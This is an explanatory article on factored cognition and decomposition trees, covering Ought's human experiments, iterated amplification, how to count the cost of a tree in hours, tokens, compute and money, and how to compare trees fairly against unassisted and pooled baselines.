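# Equal-cost baselines and budget scaling in task decomposition experiments

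## Decomposition trees and the hypothesis they test

Factored cognition is the practice of answering a hard question by splitting it into many small ones and giving each to a worker who sees little else. A worker may be a person with a few minutes or a single call to a language model. Some workers answer their question directly and others split it again, forming a decomposition tree. Answers are passed back up the tree until the worker at the top can answer the original question. AI safety researchers became interested in these trees because they might let people of ordinary ability supervise machines on questions that no one person could check.

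Much of the vocabulary, and several of the experiments with human workers, come from Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco. According to Open Philanthropy, an early funder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it to study deliberation and ways of amplifying it with machine learning. In July 2018, Ought (2018) described the project's aim as finding out whether agents "who don't know the big picture" can together answer difficult questions. It had then run only informal trials with single users. By December it had held seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, nearly all on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. It then moved on to arguments about film reviews, and by 2022 to language models. Its *Factored Cognition* primer from that year teaches readers to write programs, which it calls recipes, that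 break a task down for a model. Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a separate company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to have minimal operations for the next few years.

### A small tree, worked through

A school wants to know whether coach or train is cheaper for a return trip taking 400 pupils from Aston to a museum in Burley, 60 kilometres away. Suppose an experimenter allows 60 minutes of labour in total and at most ten minutes per worker. The table shows a tree for this question, with invented places and prices.

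| Level | Question the worker sees | Minutes received | Minutes kept | Answer sent up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is coach or train cheaper for taking 400 pupils from Aston to Burley and back in a day? | 60 | 6 | Train |
| 1 | What does it cost to hire coaches for 400 pupils for a 120 km day trip? | 27 | 7 | $5,600 |
| 1 | What does it cost to take 400 pupils from Aston to Burley and back by train? | 27 | 7 | $3,600 |
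| 2 | How many passengers does a standard hire coach seat? | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | What does it cost to hire one standard coach for a 120 km day trip? | 10 | 10 | $700 |
| 2 | What is the ordinary return rail fare for a pupil from Aston to Burley? | 10 | 10 | $12 |
| 2 | What discount does the railway give a group of 400 pupils? | 10 | 10 | 25% |

Each row is a node: one piece of work, done by one worker who sees only that piece. The worker at the root decides that the question depends on two prices. She keeps six minutes to write the sub-questions and compare the answers, and gives 27 minutes to each sub-question. The worker who gets the coach question keeps seven of his 27 minutes and gives ten to each of two further workers. From their answers he works out that 400 pupils need eight coaches, multiplies by $700 and reports $5,600. The train branch runs the same way. The minutes kept in the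 seven nodes add up to 60, which is the tree budget. Ought built this rule into Mosaic, its web application for such experiments. As Ought (2018) described it in December, each workspace (Mosaic's term for a node) has a time budget, which a user spends by working and can pass along when creating a sub-question.

The worker who looks up the rail discount doesn't know that coaches are the alternative, or that anyone is going to a museum. Her question has to contain everything she needs, so the questions in the table repeat the distance or the number of pupils. If the coach worker had asked only "What does a coach cost?", he might have received the price of a new vehicle. He might have noticed that mistake, but a one-way fare in place of a return fare would be harder to spot, and the worker at the root would see only a total.

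One person who fills all seven nodes does not reproduce these conditions, because they remember the root question and supply whatever the sub-questions leave out. In its July update, Ought planned a trial with about five participants to learn how much harder decomposition is under true isolation than when one person does the whole breakdown.

### Depth, branching and the node limit

Depth is the number of levels below the root, and branching is the number of sub-questions that a worker asks. The school-trip tree has depth 2 and branching 2. If every node above the bottom level asks *b* sub-questions (with *b* greater than 1) and the tree has depth *d*, the number of nodes is

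N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1),

which gives seven for the example. With a node limit of *L* minutes, the tree costs at most N × L.

That number grows fast. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a person who has 15 minutes for a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. One full level of delegation involves 101 workers and about 25 hours of labour. If each copy also delegates to 100 copies, the tree has 10,101 workers and uses about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A third level brings the total to about 250,000 hours.

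The node limit is the most time, text or tokens that any single node may use. It forces the workers to split the question, because without it the worker at the root could use the whole budget and answer alone. Ought first set the limit at 90 seconds per workspace in most of its SAT sessions. The participants did break the questions up, but Ought thought the frantic pace might be making the problem harder than necessary, and came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters in and 400 out. A text limit keeps the worker from reading the whole passage but lets her think for as long as she likes, so two trees with the same character limit can differ widely in hours of labour.

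Real trees are also less regular than the formula. In its film-review experiment, Ought (2020) built trees of claims. A tree of depth 0 was a bare claim about a review, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Depth 1 added quotes from the review for and against the claim, and depth 2 put subclaims between the root claim and the quotes. Each judge saw a single step, for instance one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, and a claim passed only if every step passed. An expert who had read the whole review chose the subclaims and quotes, so the experiment tests whether isolated workers can judge the pieces, not whether they can find them.

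To score a tree, an experimenter needs a ground truth, the answer that counts as correct. Factored cognition matters most for questions that nobody can answer yet, but an experiment needs questions whose answers somebody knows. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and withhold time or text from the workers. For the film reviews, Ought took the ground truth from the experts, who wrote only root claims that they thought were at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The judges worked from quotes of around 200 characters, taken from reviews that could run to 5,000. The experts' answers were not fully reliable. Ought reviewed the 21 trees (of 49) that came out wrong under one scoring rule and listed a doubtful root claim among the reasons for eight of them.

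### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that many small, self-contained pieces of work can solve hard cognitive tasks if they are combined properly. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports an Ought experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns on a puzzle. It describes "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks" that are easier than the original task. It defines a cognitive task as one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question, such as solving a mathematics problem or summarising a story. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the broader context. For example, people working on parts of a hard physics problem need not even know that the problem concerns physics, whereas in ordinary teamwork everyone knows what the team is trying to do.

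In its strongest form, the hypothesis applies to any cognitive task, divided into pieces of about ten minutes. In a footnote, Goldhaber and Evans call their wording a "loose formulation" and refer readers who want a precise one to the work of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board. The looseness matters for testing the hypothesis because the wording doesn't specify whether a tree must only match what one person could do with enough time or must exceed it, and it doesn't limit the tree's size.

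There is a decent argument that a tree of small questions can carry out any procedure that somebody already knows how to write down. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program called Affable to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. Ought reports that after a person had worked through two small expressions by answering sub-questions, the program could evaluate every later one by reusing the recorded steps. It is still unclear whether workers who have a few minutes each and cannot see the whole problem can come up with the right procedure when nobody has given them one.

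The film reviews show how decomposition could fail. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought quotes a paragraph about a long-suffering heroine that is clearly positive as a whole, although no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Judges who each see only a short quote miss that effect. Ought expected larger trees to recover it and hoped to show over time that accuracy rises with depth, so that a tree of depth 5 could settle claims that a tree of depth 2 could not. The experiment used trees no deeper than 2.

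### Iterated amplification and distillation

The hypothesis interests AI oversight researchers because a proposed training method depends on it. A model learns from a signal, such as labels or rewards, and people can supply that signal only if they can do the task or judge the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses comparing two designs for a public transit system as an example of a task for which people cannot supply this signal. Human judgments of the designs may be far from optimal, and data on how the systems perform would arrive ten years late.

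Their method, iterated amplification, builds the missing training signal from a tree of sub-questions. A person H receives the question and asks sub-questions about, for example, the usefulness and total cost of each design. Copies of the current model X answer them, and H combines the answers. H and the copies together, written Amplify^H(X), should do somewhat better than X alone. X then trains to imitate their combined answers, a step called distillation, and H starts the next round with better assistants. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. X learns to answer the simplest questions first, which lets H handle slightly harder ones, which X then learns in turn. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, although nobody has to run the full tree.

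Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems. One was to apply a given shuffle of 64 items *k* times, where applying it 2*k* times can be split into applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It made between 6,000 and 24,000 requests per task for help with the decomposition, whereas ordinary supervised training took tens of millions of labelled examples. A hand-written algorithm, not a person, answered these requests, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Testing that requires experiments with human workers in decomposition trees.

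The method does not require efficient collaboration, they write, and ten agents who together do 10% better than one already provide a useful training signal. An experimenter could check for such an advantage by giving a few hundred questions like the school trip one to single workers for ten minutes each and to trees for 60 minutes each, then counting the correct answers. But if the trees did better, it would be hard to say why, because they both divided the work among isolated people and used six times as much labour. One person with a full hour might have done just as well, and so might six people who worked separately for ten minutes each and took a vote.

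Ought also made both changes at once in its experiments. On the same 49 film-review claims, it collected 344 judgments for the trees of depth 1 and 1,552 for those of depth 2, so any gain from the extra level came with four and a half times as many judgments. The difference was even larger in the SAT sessions, where Ought estimated that questions that take one person five to ten minutes need at least one to two hours when a group factors them. If a tree beats a single worker under these conditions, it may be only because more work went into it.

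## Counting the cost of a tree in hours, calls, tokens and money

How much more work a tree takes than a single worker depends on the unit of measurement. Hours suit human workers, while experimenters with language models usually count calls, tokens or dollars. These units can give very different ratios. Twenty model calls that each read the same long text use twenty times as many input tokens as one call, but may cost only three times as much.

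### Hours of labour and elapsed time

For a tree of people, the simplest measure is the total hours worked. If every worker uses the full time limit for a node, the total is that limit multiplied by the number of nodes, *N*. The two-level version of Ought's thought experiment, with 15 minutes per worker, takes about 2,525 hours. Of its 10,101 workers, 10,000 are at the bottom of the tree, so nearly all the hours in a wide tree go to its simplest questions. Cutting five minutes from each bottom-level worker's time would save 833 hours.

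A total in hours counts every worker's time equally, whatever their pay. Suppose the three workers who split questions in the school-trip tree are specialists on $60 an hour, and the four who look up facts earn $15 an hour. The specialists do 20 of the 60 minutes of work, so the tree costs $30. One specialist doing the whole job alone would also take an hour but would cost $60.

Hours are even less useful for comparing people with models. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 professionals through the freelance marketplace Upwork, three for each of 16 office tasks, and gave the same tasks to four AI agent systems. The agents finished 88.3% to 96.6% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, but their work was worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in a review of capability metrics that comparing human and agent spending requires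 a common unit, such as dollars.

Elapsed time can be shorter than total labour because nodes can run in parallel. In the school-trip tree, the longest chain takes six minutes at the root, seven at the next level and ten at the bottom. If both branches run at the same time and nobody has to wait for a free worker, the answer arrives after 23 minutes, although the tree uses 60 minutes of labour.

In Ought's thought experiment, the assistants work so fast that their answers appear immediately. With real workers and two levels of delegation, the answer could take up to 45 minutes if all sub-questions were asked together. If every worker waited for one answer before asking the next question, the same tree could take the full 2,525 hours. A tree of isolated people also needs a large pool of them, because someone who has seen one part of the problem may recognise another. Finding 10,000 people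 who are free at the same moment would add further delay.

An equal-cost comparison should therefore match total cost and report elapsed time alongside it. Someone in a hurry might pay for a year of labour to get an answer in 45 minutes. That would be a good reason to use a tree, but not evidence that small pieces of work are more productive than one long piece.

### Calls and tokens

The number of calls is the easiest thing to count in a tree of model calls. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses this count alongside two other budgets, total tokens and money, but treats it as only a rough proxy. The paper also counts every sampled answer as a separate query, because a single request for fifty answers would otherwise count as one.

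Calls vary too much in length to be a good measure of cost. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gave every system 300 queries per task. At that limit, every task in one set cost more than $25, and every task in another cost more than $50. The comparison with earlier work also used unequal numbers of queries, because it compared single runs of 300 queries with the best of four or more runs of 300 queries each.

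Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a finer measure. One token is roughly four characters of English. The token count of a tree depends heavily on how much text each node reads. If 20 nodes each read a different twentieth of a 100,000-token text, they read 100,000 tokens in total, but if each reads the whole text, the total is two million.

The token count also grows inside a node that works in several steps, for example by running searches. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that a model call keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the software around the model sends the full context again at every step. Suppose a node starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over ten steps, the model receives 5,000 tokens, then 6,000, and so on up to 14,000, for a total of 95,000 input tokens, even though the context never exceeds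 14,000.

Providers soften this by caching, which means storing the processed form of a text so that later calls can reuse it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* therefore splits the cost of a call into four parts:

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O.

Here *R* is the number of tokens read from the cache, *W* the number written to it, *U* the number of other input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens, and each *p* is the price of one such token. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, and reading from it costs much less.

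The discount for cached tokens can change a cost estimate severalfold. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists $10 per million uncached input tokens, $1 per million cached ones and $50 per million output tokens. In one condition of its StarCraft experiments, a scenario used an average of 12.74 million input tokens, 12.59 million of them cached, and 0.06 million output tokens, for an estimated cost of $17.13. Without the discount, the same tokens would have cost about $130.

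A cost comparison has to include a saving this large, because the provider does less work. But the saving is easy to lose. The shared text must usually come at the start of each prompt, and if all 20 nodes start at once, it may not be cached yet for any of them, so the fastest way to run a tree may not be the cheapest. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) sensibly prices its runs both with and without caching. About 1.4 billion of its 2.2 billion agent input tokens, or 64%, hit the cache.

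### Why equal tokens are not equal compute

Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each token with the tokens before it. A text of *n* tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. The rest of the model's work grows in line with length. Roughly, then, the compute needed to read a text is

αn + βn²,

where α and β depend on the model. If *k* nodes each read a different part of equal length, the first term stays the same and the second falls to βn²/k. The table applies this to the 100,000-token text, at the GPT-6 Astra prices and without any surcharge for writing to the cache.

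| Who reads the text | Input tokens | Input cost | Comparisons per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call reads all of it | 100,000 | $1.00 | 5 billion |
| 20 nodes read a twentieth each | 100,000 | $1.00 | 0.25 billion |
| 20 nodes read all of it, no caching | 2,000,000 | $20.00 | 100 billion |
| 20 nodes read all of it, 19 of them from the cache | 2,000,000 | $2.90 | 5 billion |

The first two rows have the same number of tokens and the same price, but the single call makes twenty times as many comparisons. The gap in total compute is smaller because of the αn term, and it almost disappears for short texts. For long texts, matching a tree and a full-context model on tokens gives the full-context model more computation.

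Using cached text still takes computation. *Think or Remember* (2026) counts a token each time the model evaluates it, so reusing a cached token adds no evaluation, but later tokens must still attend to it. If each of the 20 nodes in the last row adds a question and answer totaling 500 tokens, those tokens require another billion comparisons with the cached text. The paper uses a separate term for the recurrent layers in some models, whose computation grows linearly with text length. It does not convert these counts into seconds or dollars, which requires a model of the particular machine or price list.

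Compute would be the fairest unit for comparing two arrangements of the same model, but outsiders can calculate it only for models whose design is public. For other models they have only the bill, which tracks compute loosely. The price per token is usually flat up to some prompt length and then jumps. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $4.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $18.00 per million tokens of output when the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. These higher rates don't apply to a tree whose nodes all stay below that length.

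### Money and moving prices

Money is the only one of these units that can combine expert time and token use in a single total. But prices change for reasons unrelated to decomposition. In 2024, *Reasoning in Token Economies* described input and output tokens as equally priced for many providers. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens now cost five times as much as its uncached input tokens.

Such changes can decide a comparison. Suppose that a tree reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000, while a single model reads 20,000 and writes 90,000, mostly reasoning. Both use 110,000 tokens, so they would cost the same if input and output tokens had the same price. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, the tree costs $1.50 and the single model $4.70, about three times as much. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates, where output costs only three times as much as input, the single model would cost a little over twice as much as the tree.

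The DeepSeek figures come from *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), which prices all its runs at the peak rates listed on 23 September 2026, with no discount for caching or off-peak use, and describes the results as standardised estimates, not invoices. Using a fixed price list makes runs comparable, but the totals are not the amounts actually paid. Prices also depend on the supplier. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* ran its Claude and GPT models through Amazon's cloud service, which added 10% to the standard rates for keeping the calls within one region.

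*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) expresses all costs in uncached input tokens instead of dollars. In this unit, an output token costs between 3 and 3.3 for the three model families it tests. The price of a cached token varies far more, from a fifth for GLM to about one thirty-first for DeepSeek. A tree that sends the same long instructions to every node would therefore look much cheaper on DeepSeek than on GLM, even if both models gave identical answers. The safest practice is to publish token counts by type, along with the prices and their date, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change.

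### When the reported tokens are wrong

All of this assumes that the token counts are right. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output. The output count in the GPT-6 Astra accounts already includes reasoning tokens, but the logs behind *Ask Your Advisor* count them separately. Adding the two counts reproduced the logged cost of all 106,662 calls in the check, whereas treating reasoning as part of the output count did not. If a node reasons for 4,000 tokens and answers in 1,000, an experimenter who reads only the output field of a log that separates the two will record a fifth of the output tokens charged.

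Logged token counts are sometimes wrong. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on problems from scientific papers, found incomplete output token counts for some models run through Anthropic's Claude Code. It estimated the missing counts from the length of the agents' text and marked the affected results. These estimates are better than the faulty counts, but they miss any reasoning that the log doesn't show.

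*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with teams of models under matched budgets of thinking tokens, defined as all tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone used an average of 1,687, according to Google's interface, but its visible reasoning averaged 251 words, or about 359 tokens. With a requested budget of 1,000, the reported average was 637 tokens and the visible reasoning was about 354. A tenfold increase in the budget therefore raised reported use less than threefold and left the length of the visible reasoning almost unchanged.

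Tran and Kiela call the reported counts highly inflated, by a factor of 4.7 in the first case, and suggest that the interface may count internal steps that never appear in the text. Google's documentation supports a more innocent explanation, that the visible text is a summary while the budget and the bill apply to the full reasoning. A 359-token summary therefore doesn't show whether the model used the reported 1,687 tokens. Nobody outside Google can see the full text, so experimenters have to trust the provider's count or do without one.

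Systems given the same token budget can use very different numbers of tokens. Google warns that a model may go over or under its budget, and it sets a minimum of 128 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one set of questions, with a requested budget of 100 tokens, Tran and Kiela recorded an average of 84 for the single model, 320 for a team that worked in sequence and 403 for a group of independent workers with a judge. The minimum probably explains much of this difference, because it applies to each call even when several calls share a small budget.

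Large budgets fail in the opposite way, because a model can stop well short of the limit. Qwen3-30B is an open model, so its reasoning tokens can be counted directly. With a cap of 10,000, it used 1,307 tokens on average when it worked alone on a set of research questions. The group with a judge used 5,571, more than four times as many. Tran and Kiela match requested budgets because, for Gemini, the request is the only quantity that a researcher controls directly. That is a defensible way to set up an experiment, but it equalizes the tokens each side is allowed to use, and an equal-cost comparison also requires a count of the tokens actually used.

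Their unit, the thinking token, is also awkward for trees because it leaves out the input each worker reads. In the sequential team, each worker receives the original question, the full plan and the output of every earlier step, and none of this counts as thinking. Passing questions and answers around is one of the main sources of overhead in splitting up a task, so a budget of thinking tokens alone understates the total token use of any system that does a lot of it.

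Newer Gemini models make exact matching even harder. For Gemini 3, Google recommends setting a thinking level such as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number of tokens, and users can't turn off thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experimenter can't impose a strict node limit on these models, but can record the billed tokens after each run and compare systems at their actual spending.

### Which costs belong in the total

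Most published totals include little beyond the cost of running the tree. METR argues that expenditure should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment when the task requires one. This is right in principle, but the count needs a limit. A reasonable rule is to include the costs that would recur in answering a new question of the same kind, plus a share of any one-off cost.

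By this rule, the work of building the tree belongs in the total. In a tree like the school-trip one, the workers write the sub-questions during hours that are already counted. In Ought's film-review experiment, one expert prepared each tree in advance and a second read the review to pick quotes for the rebuttals. The published count of 2,722 judgments leaves out this work. A depth-2 tree needed about 32 judgments, with seven or eight people judging each step. If a judgment takes two minutes, the judges of one tree worked for about an hour in total, and an hour of expert preparation would double the labour.

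Whether the experts' time should count depends on the claim. If the experiment were testing whether people can answer questions by splitting them, it would have to include all of that time, and the result would look poor, because an expert who has read the review already knows the answer. But Ought was testing only the judges. If a machine will one day build the arguments, the experts are standing in for it, and their hours are a poor guide to what the machine would cost. In that case it is best to report the judges' time and the experts' time separately.

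Workers are mostly trained once, so their training time can be spread over the questions they answer. If training a pool of workers takes *F* hours and they then answer *n* questions at *c* hours each, the total per question is c + F/n hours. With ten hours of training and trees that take an hour, that is two hours per question for ten questions and barely more than one for a thousand. Because the choice of *n* can make training look like a large or negligible part of the total, a report has to state *n*. Agent researchers already include preparatory model calls in their totals. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) spreads the calls that extract reusable skills over the runs in the same batch, and *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* adds preparation and repair calls to the calls that do the task. Improvements also tend to add overhead of this sort. To reduce errors, Ought proposed more practice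 for judges, several reviewers for each root claim and more checks on how the trees were built.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* leaves out human effort, devices and waiting time. It also subtracts the tokens that the surrounding software uses when there is no task, which came to 5,090 for GLM in its Android tests. The subtraction is harmless when one agent does one job, but a tree may incur a fixed overhead like this at every node, so the overhead belongs in the token count for splitting the work. For 20 nodes, it would come to about 102,000 tokens, roughly as many as reading the whole 100,000-token text once.

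The total should include failed runs whenever the user would have to repeat them. *NatureBench* reports average costs over valid runs, which fairly describes a run that works. But if one run in five fails after using its full budget, each completed run costs 1.25 times that average. A tree with many nodes can fail at more points than a single call, so leaving out failures favours the tree.

The cost of a check should be counted if the check is part of the system. Comparing final answers with a known ground truth only measures the system's accuracy, and a later user would not pay for it, so it can be left out. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* excludes the charges of an outside judging model from its costs, which is fair as long as the judge only scores the answers. If the judge chooses which answer to return, its cost counts. *Ask Your Advisor* follows this rule for a method in which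 a model checks its own answer before deciding whether to consult a stronger one. It meters the check separately and includes it in the reported cost. Checking by people can also take considerable time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, professionals' work became 17.7% slower when they used AI to automate a task, mainly because they had to verify and debug the results.

### Stored and reused answers

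Reusing answers from an earlier tree can also save money. Suppose a second school in Aston, with 300 pupils, plans the same trip to Burley. The number of seats in a coach, the coach hire price and the ordinary rail fare are already known, and only the group discount needs a new answer. The second tree therefore needs three fewer ten-minute nodes and takes 30 minutes instead of 60. The two trees together take 90 minutes, an average of 45 per question.

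Reusing a stored answer saves the whole call, whereas the caching that providers offer only saves the model from processing the same input again, and the model still has to write a new answer. Within one tree, the fair method is to count the labour behind a stored answer once, however many nodes use it. Across several trees, that labour should be divided among all the questions that use the answer, including the first. Reporting only the second school's 30 minutes would leave out the earlier work.

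Any baseline should have access to the same store, since a person working alone could also look up the number of seats in a coach. Reuse also changes the pattern of mistakes. If a hundred nodes use one stored answer and it is wrong, they are all wrong, whereas some would probably be right if each had answered the question separately.

### The cost of a correct answer

Even a complete total doesn't show whether the money was well spent, since a cheap method that is usually wrong may need many attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy in one number. If an attempt at a problem costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, and the attempts are independent, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get the first correct answer. The cost-of-pass is therefore

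v = C/R.

An experimenter estimates cost-of-pass by running a method many times on the same problem, recording the share of correct answers and the average number of tokens, multiplying the tokens by their prices, adding any other charges, and dividing the average cost per attempt by the share of correct answers. Suppose a single worker costs $5 per attempt and is right 25% of the time, while a tree costs $30 and is right 75% of the time. The worker's cost-of-pass is $5 / 0.25 = $20, and the tree's is $30 / 0.75 = $40. The tree is three times as accurate, but each of its correct answers costs twice as much.

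If a method never succeeds on a problem, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite. This case matters most to the factored cognition hypothesis, because a tree that sometimes solves a problem is worth any finite price compared with workers who never do. A single impossible problem also makes the average over a whole set infinite, so averages are hard to use. Erol and colleagues deal with this by letting a human expert take over whenever that is cheaper. They estimate the expert's cost from the qualifications, hourly pay and time that a problem requires, preferably using the problem writers' records, and assume that a qualified expert is almost always right. That assumption would be far too generous for a person who has ten minutes and sees only part of the question. They also found that, among models released up to early 2025, taking a majority vote over several answers rarely justified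 its cost.

The formula assumes repeated attempts until one succeeds, which only makes sense if somebody can tell when that has happened. Checking a program takes almost no effort if it has a good set of tests, but recognising a correct answer may be the hardest part of answering the questions that led oversight researchers to decomposition.

If checking costs *K* per attempt, the cost of a correct answer becomes (C + K)/R. Suppose each check costs $10 in the example above. The single worker now costs (5 + 10)/0.25 = $60 per correct answer, and the tree costs (30 + 10)/0.75, or about $53. The tree is now cheaper, although its accuracy and running cost have not changed. If nobody can check the answers, the worker's extra attempts only produce more answers to choose from, and the experimenter needs some other way to combine them.

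## Comparing the tree with unassisted workers

The baseline that takes the least time or compute to run is an unassisted worker, which is one person or one model call given the whole question, a single node's limit and no sub-questions. In the school-trip example, one person has ten minutes to find out alone whether coach or train is cheaper. She might look up the rail fare, but she would have to guess what the coaches cost.

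If trees answer more of these questions correctly than unassisted workers do, the questions were too hard for a single node, and the sub-answers brought useful information up to the root. That is a real finding, although the extra labour could still explain it, since a tree gets 60 minutes of work and an unassisted worker gets ten. It would be more informative if the trees answered fewer questions correctly, because splitting the question must then have done more harm than the extra 50 minutes did good.

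Experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, use a similar baseline. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge model first answers from the problem alone. Other conditions show it a proposed answer, the answer with a critic's opening verdict, or a full exchange between the two sides, to show which addition makes a difference. Each addition also gives the judge the results of more work by other models.

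### The pooled baseline

The pooled baseline uses as many unassisted workers as it takes to match the tree's total working time. Each worker answers the whole question independently, and the experimenter combines their answers by vote or average. The school-trip tree has seven nodes but matches the total time of only six unassisted workers, because its upper nodes used less than the ten minutes they were allowed. If the tree does better than these six workers, extra labour alone can't explain the result.

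Voting works by cancelling errors. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of three voters who are each wrong with probability *p*, independently of one another. On a question with two possible answers, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

A majority vote among three independent voters lowers the error rate to 35% if each voter is wrong 40% of the time, but raises it to 65% if each is wrong 60% of the time.

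Most sets of questions contain both cases. Suppose that workers are right 75% of the time on 70 questions out of 100, and only 20% of the time on the other 30, which have misleading wording. A single worker then averages 58.5%. Six workers who vote, and toss a coin if they tie, get 64.5%. A thousand would get almost exactly 70%, because the majority would be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, for repeated samples from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. When there are many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most workers are wrong. For example, if 30% of workers correctly calculate a rail fare of $3,600 and the rest scatter over a dozen other figures, the vote still selects $3,600.

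According to *Odds Law* (2026), a majority vote between two answers converges on the truth as voters are added, even when they share errors, as long as whatever they have in common never pushes the whole group below chance. The shared influence then only slows the improvement. But if some questions mislead most of the group, adding voters won't remove those errors. A majority vote can even do worse than the average voter. For example, if three workers each get four out of ten questions wrong, and their twelve errors fall on the same six questions, two per question, the majority is wrong on six.

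Language models share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unknown quantities. It found that thirty answers from a typical model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth only 1.65. Some of the shared error may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

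*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but an experimenter can't identify that model without checking its answers. For the pooled baseline, it is therefore fairer to compare the vote with an average model.

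The voting rule also affects the comparison. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks and found that the best number of votes to require depends on the relative harm of accepting something false and rejecting something true. So if an experimenter tunes the tree's rule to avoid false acceptances, they should tune the pooled baseline's rule the same way. Otherwise the tree may do better only because its voting rule was better tuned.

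Beating a good pooled baseline is therefore meaningful, but the baseline can be easy to beat on questions that nobody can answer within the node limit. If ten minutes isn't enough to estimate the cost of either form of transport, all six people will guess, and a vote among them will stay at chance. A better result from the tree would show that dividing the labour works better than repeating the same short attempt, but not that splitting an hour into ten-minute pieces is a sensible way to use it.

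### Ought's experiment on film reviews

Ought's film-review experiment had no pooled baseline, which makes its results hard to interpret. Experts wrote claims about 51 reviews by Roger Ebert. The analysis covers the 49 claims (24 true and 25 false) for which every step of the tree had at least four judgments. Each of the 2,722 judgments was a probability from 0% to 100%.

Ought combined the judgments of each step by taking a chosen percentile of them and comparing it with a threshold. At depth 2, for example, a step passed if the first percentile of its judgments, which is close to the lowest judgment, was above 23%. Suppose seven judges give a step 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The first percentile is about 22%, so the step fails. The whole claim also fails, because every step had to pass, even though six of the seven judges thought this step was probably sound.

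After seeing the data, Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%. The table shows the results.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the tree | None | Quotes for and against the claim | Subclaims, with quotes for and against |
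| Total judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgments per tree | About 17 | About 7 | About 32 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The acceptance counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims, not 49, so they seem to include the two trees that Ought left out of the rest of its analysis. This discrepancy is small, but the differences between the depths are also small. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

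Depth 0 is weaker than a proper unassisted worker because its judges saw only the claim, while an unassisted worker with the same text limit as a node would also have seen a few hundred characters of the review. The judges could rely on little except general knowledge of films, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. The baseline is still useful because it shows that people couldn't guess the answers from the wording of the claims.

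Depth 1 beat depth 0 with fewer than half as many judgments per claim, so extra judging can't explain the improvement. The judges did better because experts had read the review and shown them relevant quotes, so the result is unsurprising.

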